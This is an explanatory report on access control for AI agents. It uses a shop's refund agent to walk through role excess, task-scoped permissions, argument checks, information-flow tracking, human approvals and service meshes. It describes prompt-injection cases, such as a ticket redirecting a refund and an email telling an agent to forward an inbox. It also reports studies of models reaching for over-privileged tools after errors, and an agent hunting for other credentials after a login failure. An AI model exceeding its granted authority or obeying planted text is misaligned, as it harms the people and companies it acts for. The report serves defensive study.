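Suppose the shop gives the refund agent the "support agent" role that it wrote for Maria's team, but lowers the refund limit to $50. The role has eight permissions, and the agent needs only four of them, in narrower form, to handle the ticket about the $40 lamp.

| Permission in the role | What the lamp ticket needs |
|---|---|
| Read any ticket | This ticket |
| Look up any order | This order |
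| Refund up to $50 on any order | Up to $40 on this order |
| Email any customer | This customer |
| Cancel any order | Nothing |
| Change any delivery address | Nothing |
| Issue store credit to any customer | Nothing |
| Close any account | Nothing |

The excess is the set of permissions in the role that the task does not need, and its share of the role is

$$\frac{|P_{\text{role}} \setminus P_{\text{task}}|}{|P_{\text{role}}|}$$

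Counting rows puts the excess at 4/8, or 50%, which is far too low because even the four useful rows cover every customer. If the shop has 10,000 customers, each with one ticket and one order, the role contains 80,000 pairs of an operation and a customer. The ticket requires only 4 of them, so the excess is 99.995%. The role also allows refunds of up to $500,000, while the task requires $40.

If an administrator removed the four unused rows, the excess would fall to zero by the first count. By the second count it would still be 99.99%, because the role would contain 40,000 pairs and the ticket needs only 4. Most of the reduction comes from restricting each operation to one customer.

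### Whether unpredictability breaks RBAC

Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* that traditional RBAC cannot govern agents because agents' behaviour is non-deterministic. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) similarly argues that fixed permissions tied to an identity do not suit programs whose actions depend on context.

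This is an unconvincing objection to RBAC. Companies adopted roles for people, who are also unpredictable, and the access check has never depended on predicting behavior. Its result is the same whether fixed code, an employee or a language model produced the request.

A narrower version of the claim holds. An engineer can limit a fixed program's role to a known list of calls, but can't do this for an agent because its next task is unknown. Making the agent's output repeatable would not change that.

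Other differences between agents and people matter more. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) points out that access control for people grants broad privileges and relies on most users acting in good faith, on audits to deter the rest, and on limits on how fast a person can act.

Speed is the easiest to quantify. If Maria can process 12 refunds an hour, a mistaken belief about the refund policy costs at most $2,400 an hour at her $200 limit. An agent that issues a refund every two seconds can issue 1,800 an hour, or $90,000 even at $50 each. The two RBAC relations don't limit how often someone uses a permission.

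Repeated actions can also do harm that no single action does. Du and colleagues describe an injected log entry that induces an agent to restart a service repeatedly. The agent is allowed to restart the service, so each call passes the permission check, but the repeated restarts keep the service down.

An agent also discovers some of its needs while working. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority, and that different routes to the same goal need different permissions. People discover needs as they work too, but Maria's job limits what hers can be. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. With an older, broad type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every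 repository that its user can reach. A narrower token would fix this for that task, but the user might next ask the assistant to repair some code, which requires write access.

Agents' lack of personal accountability may matter most. A support worker who looks up an ex-partner's address could lose her job, and this threat is part of why companies can tolerate loose roles. An agent has no job to lose, and although its employer can hold Maria responsible for the agent's call, she may never have seen it.

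### What models do with power they don't need

Surplus permissions would be less of a worry if agents didn't use them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 11 models and 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it, but three had more power than necessary. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools used the normal personnel process, while one of the more powerful tools wrote directly to the employee database. The ordinary tools also returned temporary errors, to test how the models reacted.

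Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2.6%. Failures of the ordinary tools caused much of this. In 5 scenarios GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool, but in 13 it turned to one after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It lowered the rate for one small model from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised it for another from 50.4% to 60.7%.

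Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models and labelled each tool with its power, for example "administer, cost 9/10". On most models, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. Qwen3.5-397B's rate of premature use fell from 38.4% to 19.1%, but it often tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one anyway. The share of tasks it finished with ordinary tools alone rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. Adding an instruction to follow least privilege raised that share to 51.1%.

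Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely turned to more powerful tools, but without labels or the instruction it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and reported the failure. The benchmark scores this as incomplete, though a company might prefer a reported failure to a direct write to the employee database.

The scenarios exaggerate how often this would happen in normal use, because every ordinary tool failed on its first call. When nothing failed, two of the Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 6% to 8% of scenarios. The models are also no longer the latest. *FORTIS* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on choosing among skills with different levels of access. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that *FORTIS* still found substantial over-use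 of privilege, which grew when requests were incomplete.

Tu and Tu trained a small model to use less authority, and the share of runs in which it used more than it needed fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. They present this training as an addition to permission checks. In Yang and colleagues' scenarios, withholding the three powerful tools would have brought every model's rate to zero without making any task impossible.

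### Computing permissions for each task

A task-scoped system grants permissions when a task starts and withdraws them when it ends. Something has to turn a request like "deal with the broken lamp" into a list of permissions, and designs differ in what produces that list and what information it uses.

- Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, uses a small classifier that reads the task description before the agent starts. The agent gets a permission only if the classifier predicts it, the department's role includes it, and no rule forbids the combination, such as reading a database and also making web requests.
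- In RATION, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as a named recipient or a spending cap, and assigns the task to a category. Past runs in that category supply a list of tools and thresholds for the number of calls and the amount of text processed. The default threshold is the 95th percentile of harmless runs.
- *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAUTH, in which the services themselves authorize only the operations that the task's text implies. They block vague tasks, so the agent should first replace an indirect reference with the actual value.
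- Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, which selects permissions to cover the agent's proposed plan, and DRIFT, which can revise its limits during the run.

The choice of text is a security decision. For the lamp, the ticket is the most informative text, but a customer wrote it, and a ticket that mentions three other orders could produce permission to refund all of them. Noyan accepts that his classifier will grant too much if someone tampers with the description, which is one reason to keep the role as an upper limit. Zhou and Zhang distinguish sources that may inform a decision from sources that may grant authority. In the shop, Maria's instruction can authorize work on one order, and the order database can inform that work by supplying the price.

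For short jobs, permissions can end with the task. Noyan suggests creating an agent for one task and deleting it afterwards. For longer jobs, Parkinson and colleagues' elastic scheme, which nobody has yet tested, gives more powerful permissions shorter leases. The maximum lease is $L/w$, where $w$ is the permission's power. With $L$ at 60 minutes, an agent could hold a read permission ($w=1$) for an hour and a write permission ($w=3$) for 20 minutes.

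If the derived set of permissions is too broad, the agent has access it doesn't need, and the system restricts it less than it appears to. If the set is too narrow, the agent fails, looks for another way to do the task or asks a person for more access. Tu and Tu report that leading models made both mistakes when setting permissions in an earlier benchmark, withholding access that a task required while granting access that it did not.

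RATION treats its two sources differently for this reason. It blocks any call that breaks a limit in the request or uses a tool outside the list. When a run passes a threshold based on past behaviour, it holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by 50%. On the hardest of four benchmarks, this cut successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5% without lowering the task success rate. The threshold is a weak barrier on its own, because the agent prompted to reconsider may be the one under attack, and after three interruptions the threshold is about 3.4 times its original value.

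### How much the scoping removes, and what it breaks

Noyan tested his design on 600 synthetic office tasks from six departments of an invented company, using 500 for training and 100 for testing. Each of the 15 possible permissions was weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, department roles alone reduced the weighted exposure by 27.9%, and roles combined with the classifier reduced it by 84.4%.

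Noyan points out that this score also counts permissions the system removed by mistake, so granting nothing would score 100%. The system removed at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks, or 23% once the roles applied as well. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a 10% limit on such tasks for use in a company, along with a minimum precision, and no configuration met both. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier, only 11% of tasks lacked a permission they needed, but 42% received at least one they didn't need, compared with 23% for the small classifier at the same thresholds.

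The rules against dangerous combinations had no effect while the small classifier was working. When the classifier was bypassed, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. A role often contains both permissions in a forbidden pair even when the task uses only one. Noyan recommends checking for the pair when the agent tries to use the second permission, but did not test this.

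Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, find out what a task needs by experiment. They remove tools in a sandbox, a resettable copy of the environment, and see whether the agent still succeeds. The necessity of tool $t$, given a set $S$ of other tools, is

$$N(t) = \Pr[\text{success} \mid S \text{ with } t] - \Pr[\text{success} \mid S \text{ without } t]$$

One task was to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Without the tool for reading cloud files, the success rate fell from 93% to 5%. Agents had used the command line in 31% of runs, but removing it made no measurable difference because they could read a copy of the logs another way. A company that built the agents' role from usage records, as companies often do for people, would have kept the command line.

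A learned model then estimates the effect of untested removals, and PRISM groups the tasks into an average of 6.7 roles. A separate program assigns each new session to a role from the task description alone. Across 325 benchmark tasks, roles had an average of 9.9 tools, compared with 45.7 under full access. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks with these roles and 79.4% with full access, a difference that was not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues also found that the "blast radius", the share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from the worst starting point, fell from 100% to 15.9%.

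In 6.8% of sessions, PRISM could not determine which of two roles applied, so it granted only the tools common to both and required a user's confirmation for the rest. Luo and colleagues expect more confirmation requests, and more failed tasks, if the mix of work changes and nobody updates the roles. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-4o, which may find fewer ways around a missing tool than current models do.

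PRISM still uses roles, and it lost far less work than Noyan's per-task classifier. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that the main fault in many deployments is that a role covers an employee's whole job, and that a few roles fitted to kinds of task could remove much of the excess privilege.

### Do machine-readable tasks change the economics?

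Noyan argues that companies settled for roles because adjusting an employee's permissions for every task took too much time and coordination. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can adjust its permissions in milliseconds. His classifier for this took about fourteen minutes to train on one GPU. It also doesn't need to improve as the agent becomes more capable, because it classifies only the request.

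But many employees' tasks were already machine-readable. Maria's ticket sits in a database, and products that grant temporary access on request have existed for years. The hard part was working out what a sentence like "sort out this customer's delivery" requires. Language models have made that easier for Maria's tasks as well as the agent's. Agents differ in that all their work starts from a written request, whereas Maria also acts on phone calls and her own initiative.

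The task description may also not show which permissions the agent needs. For example, "Fix the failing build" doesn't identify where the fault is. The available permissions may also be too coarse for any classifier to use well. In Noyan's test, a single permission to read databases accounted for 34% of the remaining weighted excess because it covered both harmless and sensitive data.

There is still little direct evidence from tests with live agents. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compared broad and task-scoped permissions in 96 runs of one small model. Scoping reduced successful attacks by 33 or 58 percentage points, depending on the method of comparison, but its effect on ordinary task success was too uncertain to rule out either a large loss or a large gain. The model never completed the refund task under either policy.

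The claim is strongest for work like refunds, where an attribute rule tied to the order number gives almost the exact permissions in the table, so the shop doesn't need a classifier. For open-ended work such as programming, it is more reasonable to start with read access and add short write leases as the need arises. There is no evidence yet that this works without constant interruptions.

### Eight months in a cloud network

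Malik and colleagues, all at Microsoft, report on a system that controls more than 20 agents working on network infrastructure across hundreds of data centres. Despite their case against traditional RBAC, its outermost layer is an ordinary role check. Four narrower layers follow:

1. The agent's or person's group must have access to the platform.
2. The role must include the tool, such as the service that describes the network's layout.
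3. It must include the particular function, such as reading a device's details.
4. The arguments must fit a pattern, which might exclude every production environment.
5. The circumstances must fit, for example an active incident and at most ten devices.

An agent has only the access that the permissions of the person it works for, its own role and the circumstances all allow. Agents can read from core systems and network devices but never write to them directly. To change something, an agent requests a playbook, which is a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have reviewed and tested. The playbook, rather than the agent, holds the write permission.

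Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorized writes, largely because of the ban on direct writes, and blocked all 47 privilege escalation attempts that they detected. The system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, which would be one or two a day at about 450 agent operations a day. This is much better than Noyan's one task in five, but Malik's agents have known specialities and hand-written policies, and a single task can involve many operations.

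The agents regularly tried to call tools outside their role because the models assumed abilities they lacked. Malik and colleagues therefore consider it essential to deny anything that a policy doesn't explicitly allow. They also found that permission to call a function was too broad without limits on its arguments, since an agent allowed to "query devices" can map the whole network. Refusals at the argument layer were the most common throughout.

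Fine-grained rules need a lot of upkeep. In the fourth month, Microsoft handed each policy to the team that owned the tool, as a readable file that changes only after review. The median time for a policy change fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 a month to 1.4. This arrangement depends on every team knowing enough about security to write a sound policy. When an agent's access is tied to a person, that person must have an active session, so the agent may lack access if an incident starts at night and nobody is logged in.

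## Checking each action when an authorized agent can be misled

The shop can give its refund agent a verified identity, a token that traces its authority back to Maria, and permissions that expire when the ticket closes. These measures limit which refunds the agent can issue. But the agent still reads a ticket written by a customer, and the measures don't show whether a particular refund came from Maria's request or from something the customer planted in the text.

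### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, a name from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, retells the original case. On a shared computer, the FORTRAN compiler had permission to write to a protected system directory because it kept its usage statistics there. The directory also held the billing file. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when a user chose the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

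Gallo turns this into a definition. Let $\mathrm{Priv}(p)$ be the set of operations on resources that $p$ may perform. A user $U$ has confused a deputy $D$ if

$$(o,r) \notin \mathrm{Priv}(U), \qquad (o,r) \in \mathrm{Priv}(D),$$

and $D$ performs operation $o$ on resource $r$ because of a request from $U$.

In the shop, the customer is $U$ and the refund agent is $D$. Suppose the refund tool accepts an order number, an amount and a destination account. The ticket about the lamp contains text that looks like an instruction from the shop, and the model follows it and sends the $40 to an account that never paid for the lamp. The certificate is genuine, the token correctly identifies Maria and the agent, the role includes refunds, and $40 is below both the agents' limit and the price of the order. All these checks are correct, but they concern only the agent and Maria, and the customer never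 contacts the payment service.

Gallo proposes attenuating permissions along the chain of requests that caused an action, so that a deputy can't use its own permissions instead. This would have protected the billing file, because the user who started the chain had no right to change it. It helps less with the ticket, because Maria, who starts that chain, is allowed to issue refunds, and the customer's text enters partway along as data. The rule would stop the redirected refund only if Maria's initial request already limited the payment to the original card.

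*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that the harm from prompt injection depends on what the agent is authorized to do as well as on how robust the model is. An agent that cannot send messages outside the company cannot leak a document by message, whatever text it reads. The argument is sound, but many agents are useful because they can send messages or move money. For those agents, the company has to check individual actions.

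### Permission to use a tool and permission to make a call

Giving the agent a refund tool lets it request refunds, but each call needs a separate decision about whether the agent may send that amount to that account for that customer. Checking the format of the arguments isn't enough, because an attacker's account number can be correctly formatted too.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for this second check in three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for connecting agents to payments. For the June 2026 audit, Mellafe Zuvic traced specific versions of the public source code from the model's request to the tool's execution, looking for code that compares the argument values with a policy and refuses the call if they violate it.

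All three toolkits restrict which tools an agent has, but none checks argument values against a policy by default. Developers can add a check or a human approval step. Stripe's toolkit offers a list of permitted actions and API keys with limited permissions, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. The lack of a default check is consistent with Dantuluri and Sundi's result for LangGraph. The audit did not cover Stripe's servers, which may check more.

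To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic scripted a model output that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated payment system. Mellafe Zuvic's checker, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the new account was not on the operator's list. ScopeGate also blocked 48 prepared evasions and all 29 unauthorized attempts by an attacking model that could read the reason for each refusal. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

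These are small tests of the author's own tool, and they exposed a bug. An early version rejected any amount above the limit, but it accepted the special value "not a number" because checking whether that value is above a limit always returns false. The corrected version accepts an amount only if it is a finite number within the permitted range.

The check appears to matter most for cheaper models. In a companion test of 27 models, 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorized action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. A shop that handles thousands of tickets a day would be tempted to use a low-cost model.

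### Rules on calls and their arguments

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a list of rules between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules and blocks any call that matches none of them. For the lamp refund, a rule could allow a refund only on this order, for at most $40, to the card on record.

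In Progent, a language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and revises them as the agent gathers more information. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. The initial rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The rule-writing model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. This widens the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
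3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing posts to that name only, which narrows the permissions and takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to do so, no rule allows it to send email, and Progent blocks the call.

Rule changes made without approval must satisfy the attenuation condition, which requires the new set of permitted calls to lie inside the old one. A solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions lies inside another, checks this. Even if a planted instruction fools the rule-writing model into permitting calls outside the old set, the solver will still classify the change as a widening.

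Mellafe Zuvic objects to any design in which a model sets the limits on its own calls, because text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the limits. Progent's safeguard against this depends on someone refusing bad expansions of those limits. Shi and colleagues ran their main tests with every expansion approved automatically, to represent a careless user, and the share of successful attacks still fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task success on both benchmarks stayed close to its level without the defense.

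Those tests used GPT-4o, an old model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% succeeded with it. Most of the failures on Agent Security Bench involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to resources instead of tools. An application arranges its resources in a tree, such as year, month and day for a calendar, and supplies a function that works out what each call needs. If a call needs the resources $N$ and the user has granted $H_1, \dots, H_k$ for that type of action, the system allows the call only if

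$$N \setminus (H_1 \cup \dots \cup H_k) = \varnothing.$$

In the demonstration, the user grants the agent read access to a calendar for June 2026. The agent can then see June, but the system blocks a request for July. It also blocks the agent from creating an event on 29 June, because reading and creating are separate actions. The same grants apply when the agent works through a web browser, where the system covers the parts of the page that the agent may not use.

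With AC4A, a company that adds a second way to reach the calendar doesn't have to write the limit again, as it would with rules on tools. But AC4A cannot yet compare amounts, so it could confine the refund agent to one order but couldn't cap the refund at $40. Someone also has to maintain the mapping from calls and page elements to resources, which Sharma and Grossman consider its biggest practical limitation. They present two case studies but don't measure how many attacks AC4A blocks or how many legitimate tasks it prevents.

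### Rules on combinations of actions

Some harm comes from two calls that are each acceptable. An agent may need to read customer records for one job and send email for another, but an agent that does both in one session can send the records to anyone. Muruaga handles this with a set $X$ of pairs of action types that must not occur together. Given the set $H$ of action types the agent has already used in the session, a gateway refuses a new action of type $t$ if

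$$\exists\, t' \in H : \{t, t'\} \in X.$$

If $X$ contains the pair "read confidential data" and "send outside the company", an agent that has read a confidential file can still share it with a colleague, but the gateway blocks any email it tries to send to an outside address. An attacker could try to have the agent copy the data into a harmless-looking file and send that instead. Longer forbidden sequences, such as read, write, send, cover this case.

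Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome if $X$ includes at least one necessary pair for every such outcome and the gateway handles actions one at a time. The first condition is demanding. On InjecAgent, a benchmark with 544 data-theft cases, a complete $X$ blocked every attack, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing. The rules also did little against single-action attacks, 60.4% of which still got through.

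To test the rules without relying on the model to fall for anything, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly into AgentDojo runs, after the agent's first legitimate call. Attacks that send data or money out had succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of task, and now none did. Unwanted deletions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. The system as a whole, which also checks the declared purpose of the session and requires approval for high-impact actions, had a clear cost in completed tasks:

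| AgentDojo tasks | No rules | All rules, no approvals available | All rules, simulated approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack messaging | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Across all 949 combinations of task and attack, the loss was 13.9 percentage points without approvals and 8.6 with them. Muruaga also ran Progent with hand-written rules on the same model. Both systems stopped every attack in that comparison, and Progent's task completion rate was 1.6 points higher on average. This suggests that good rules on arguments already cover most of what AgentDojo tests.

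Combination rules are awkward for the refund agent because it has to read orders and email customers on nearly every ticket, so a ban on that pair would stop its work. Muruaga lets a session's declared purpose cancel a forbidden pair, but that would remove the protection this agent most needs. The shop would do better to define narrower action types, such as one for emailing the customer on the current ticket and another for emailing anyone else. The history also resets with each session, so the rules would not stop an agent from reading a file in one session and sending it in the next.

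*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which applies mandatory access control to systems in which agents send each other requests. Under mandatory access control, neither users nor agents can change the rules. An administrator labels every agent, tool and database. SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves among them and, depending on the path, blocks the action, asks the user or allows it. In a smart home, an administrator could forbid any path from a guest's message to the front-door lock. If the owner asks the agent to read the guest's messages and one contains an instruction to open the door, SEAgent detects the forbidden path in the graph and blocks the call.

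Ji and colleagues report that none of the tested attacks succeeded, including those in which one agent misused another's authority, and that task success matched that of an unprotected agent. In the same evaluation, IsolateGPT, an earlier design that gives each tool its own isolated model, reduced task success by up to 34%. Ji and colleagues assume, however, that an agent exceeds its authority only when hostile input prompts it to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents with no attacker, including one in which an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

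### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tackles the missing boundary between instructions and data by using two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on one of its successors, summarises the design. With the refund agent it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees Maria's request but never the ticket. It writes a short program that reads the ticket, extracts the order number, looks up the order, refunds its price to the card on record and emails the customer.
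2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. When it needs a value from free text, it gives the text to a second model that cannot call tools.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

A planted instruction in the ticket can change the order number that the second model extracts, but it can't add a step to the program. If the program had taken the destination account from the ticket, the label would show this, and a rule that accepts accounts only from the payment records would refuse the refund. Progent's rules could also stop this payment if they listed the right account, whereas CaMeL's rule only has to specify where a valid account must come from. The shop would still need a rule that the order must belong to the customer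 who wrote the ticket, since the customer can supply someone else's order number.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited connections. An agent in a sandbox that permits email can send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message, whereas CaMeL can refuse the message because of where its contents came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python, because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove in advance where information will go. *CaMeLoT* addresses that problem with temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, which lets software verify properties of a plan before it runs.

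CaMeL's protection comes from its structure, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. But that structure also makes it less flexible. Its planner can't plan the steps on Alice's to-do list without having seen the list, so CaMeL is a poor fit for Progent's example. Shi and colleagues also object that CaMeL lowers task success and requires developers to rebuild the agent, whereas Progent can be added to an existing one.

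Zhou and Zhang describe later systems that relax or extend the design. Fides keeps the usual loop, in which the agent chooses each step after seeing the last result, and tracks how confidential and trustworthy the agent's data is. Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for trusted instructions and tool data, so that one agent's data doesn't reach another's planner as instructions.

Even a well-labelled value can have too much influence over a decision. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a program checks with a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". That answer can't contain a planted instruction, but it still determines whether a confidential document leaves the company. The refund program has the same weakness if it uses the second model to check whether the lamp arrived broken, because the only evidence is the customer's account.

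### Approvals that no longer match the action

In their November 2026 survey, Zhou and Zhang divide research on agents' access control into four groups: deriving policies, identity and delegation, checks on actions and resources, and control of information flow. They argue that a limit can be lost as it passes between components, even if each component works correctly. For example, a policy might allow an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system that issues the credential might record only "may send mail". The mail server would then accept a message to Bob, because the credential is valid and the server has no record of the original limit. The shop's $40 limit would be lost in the same way if its token carried only an ordinary OAuth scope.

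An approval can also be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Suppose Maria approves the $40 refund at 2:00, and the agent then waits for a slow service. At 2:03 a colleague refunds the same lamp over the phone, and at 2:05 the agent pays again. The approval was correct when Maria gave it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and it long predates agents. Agents make it more common because they may work for hours after an approval and change their plans along the way.

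Muruaga ties each approval to one exact action, its arguments and the session, and the agent can use the approval only once. This prevents the agent from getting approval for one refund and issuing another, but it doesn't help when the action stays the same and the circumstances change. In AC4A, by contrast, permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent with permission to move a meeting could later use that permission to delete a different meeting on the same day.

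*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that records what each approval depends on. Suppose a traveller authorizes a fare of up to $100, and the agent finds one for $80. The graph links the planned payment to that version of the quote and to the traveller's limit. If the fare rises to $120, the quote is out of date and the system has to recalculate the payment. The new amount exceeds the limit, so the system asks the traveller about the extra $20 and leaves a companion's unaffected booking alone. It also checks again immediately before execution. In the paper's tests with three models on airline and shopping tasks, the system improved both the safety of actions and task success.

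A late check shortens the gap but doesn't close it. To close it, the payment service has to check for an earlier refund and issue the new one as a single operation. Withdrawing the approval after the agent has submitted a request may be too late, because revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel a payment the service is already processing.

### Asking a person

When fixed rules can't settle a case, designers usually hand it to a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files, and Anthropic found that they accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

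A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. The same 2026 article reports a more worrying result from a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, in which Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its own replacement for the prompts, but neither fact easily explains the decline over a session.

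The replacement is a second model that reviews each action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Planted text in a tool result therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It blocked 89% of the commands from the experiment. Anthropic's earlier results on harder cases were weaker, with the reviewer missing 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorize an agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

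With a person reviewing the rules in Progent's approval step, Shi and colleagues cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, but they assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness. The results from Anthropic's testers suggest that many real reviewers would do worse. But only 6% of Progent's updates needed approval, so a reviewer would see far fewer prompts.

People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Zhou and Zhang recommend grouping related operations into one clearly limited request and reusing an approval as long as its conditions still hold. For the lamp, Maria could approve one $40 refund to the original card and one email to the customer in a single prompt that shows the amount and the destination. Separate prompts for reading the ticket,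 looking up the order, issuing the refund and sending the email would risk consent fatigue.

### Permitted actions that are bad decisions

Suppose the customer dropped the lamp and lied about it. The agent believes the story and refunds $40 for the right order to the right card, with Maria's approval. No rule on arguments, combinations or data sources would block the refund. Even without a lie, the agent could wrongly issue a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow, or choose one when a replacement would have been cheaper.

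Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that access control can keep actions within the granted permissions but can't ensure that the agent performs the correct one. Muruaga says the design doesn't try to solve the problem of poor choices within the permitted scope. Of the 18 attacks that got past those rules in the AgentDojo tests, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, such as adding a false calendar event when the task also involved changing the calendar. Shi and colleagues removed two attacks from their tests because the planted text only steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, and they thought even a person could not have recognised this as an attack.

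The shop could turn some bad decisions into rule violations by writing down more of its policy, for example that a refund for breakage requires a photo, though someone would still have to judge the photo. A daily cap on refunds would limit the loss from repeated mistakes, but someone would have to review the decisions to find those mistakes.

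## Service meshes, gateways and network isolation

If the harness enforces the shop's daily cap on refunds, every team that builds an agent must write the cap again, and an agent that can run its own code may bypass the harness and call the payment service directly. Ordinary services have the same problem, and engineers usually solve it by moving such checks into proxies. A proxy receives a request, applies rules to it and passes it on. A service mesh puts proxies between all the services in a system, while a gateway is a shared proxy that all calls of a certain kind, such as calls to language models, must pass through.

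### One request through a mesh

Suppose the shop runs Istio, a widely used open-source mesh, and the refund agent asks the payment service for the $40 refund. According to Istio's *Security* page, the request goes through these steps:

1. The harness sends the request as usual. Network settings on its machine redirect the request to a proxy that runs beside the harness, called a sidecar.
2. This sidecar contacts the payment service's sidecar, and the two exchange certificates that prove each program's workload identity. The harness's sidecar also checks that the account on the other certificate may run the payment service. Without this check, an attacker who diverted the traffic could answer with a genuine certificate from some other service.
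3. The sidecars set up an encrypted connection and send the request across it.
4. The payment service's sidecar compares the request with its rules, which might let "refund-agent" create refunds but not change payout accounts. It can also limit the number of requests per minute. If the request passes, the sidecar hands it to the payment service.
5. Both sidecars report measurements, such as how long the request took and whether it failed.

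Neither the harness nor the payment service needs any code for this. Istio's *Architecture* page uses the term "data plane" for the proxies that carry requests. A separate control plane issues certificates, turns the operator's rules into settings for each proxy and sends out those settings. Requests never pass through the control plane. New settings don't reach every proxy at once, so when an operator tightens the rules, the proxies for some copies of a service may briefly keep applying the old ones.

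Installing a mesh restricts little by itself. By default, Istio allows every request to a service that has no authorization rules, and its proxies accept unencrypted traffic. Istio's *Security Best Practices* recommends denying everything and listing what to allow. If the operator forgets an entry, a legitimate request fails, which is usually better than letting an illegitimate one through.

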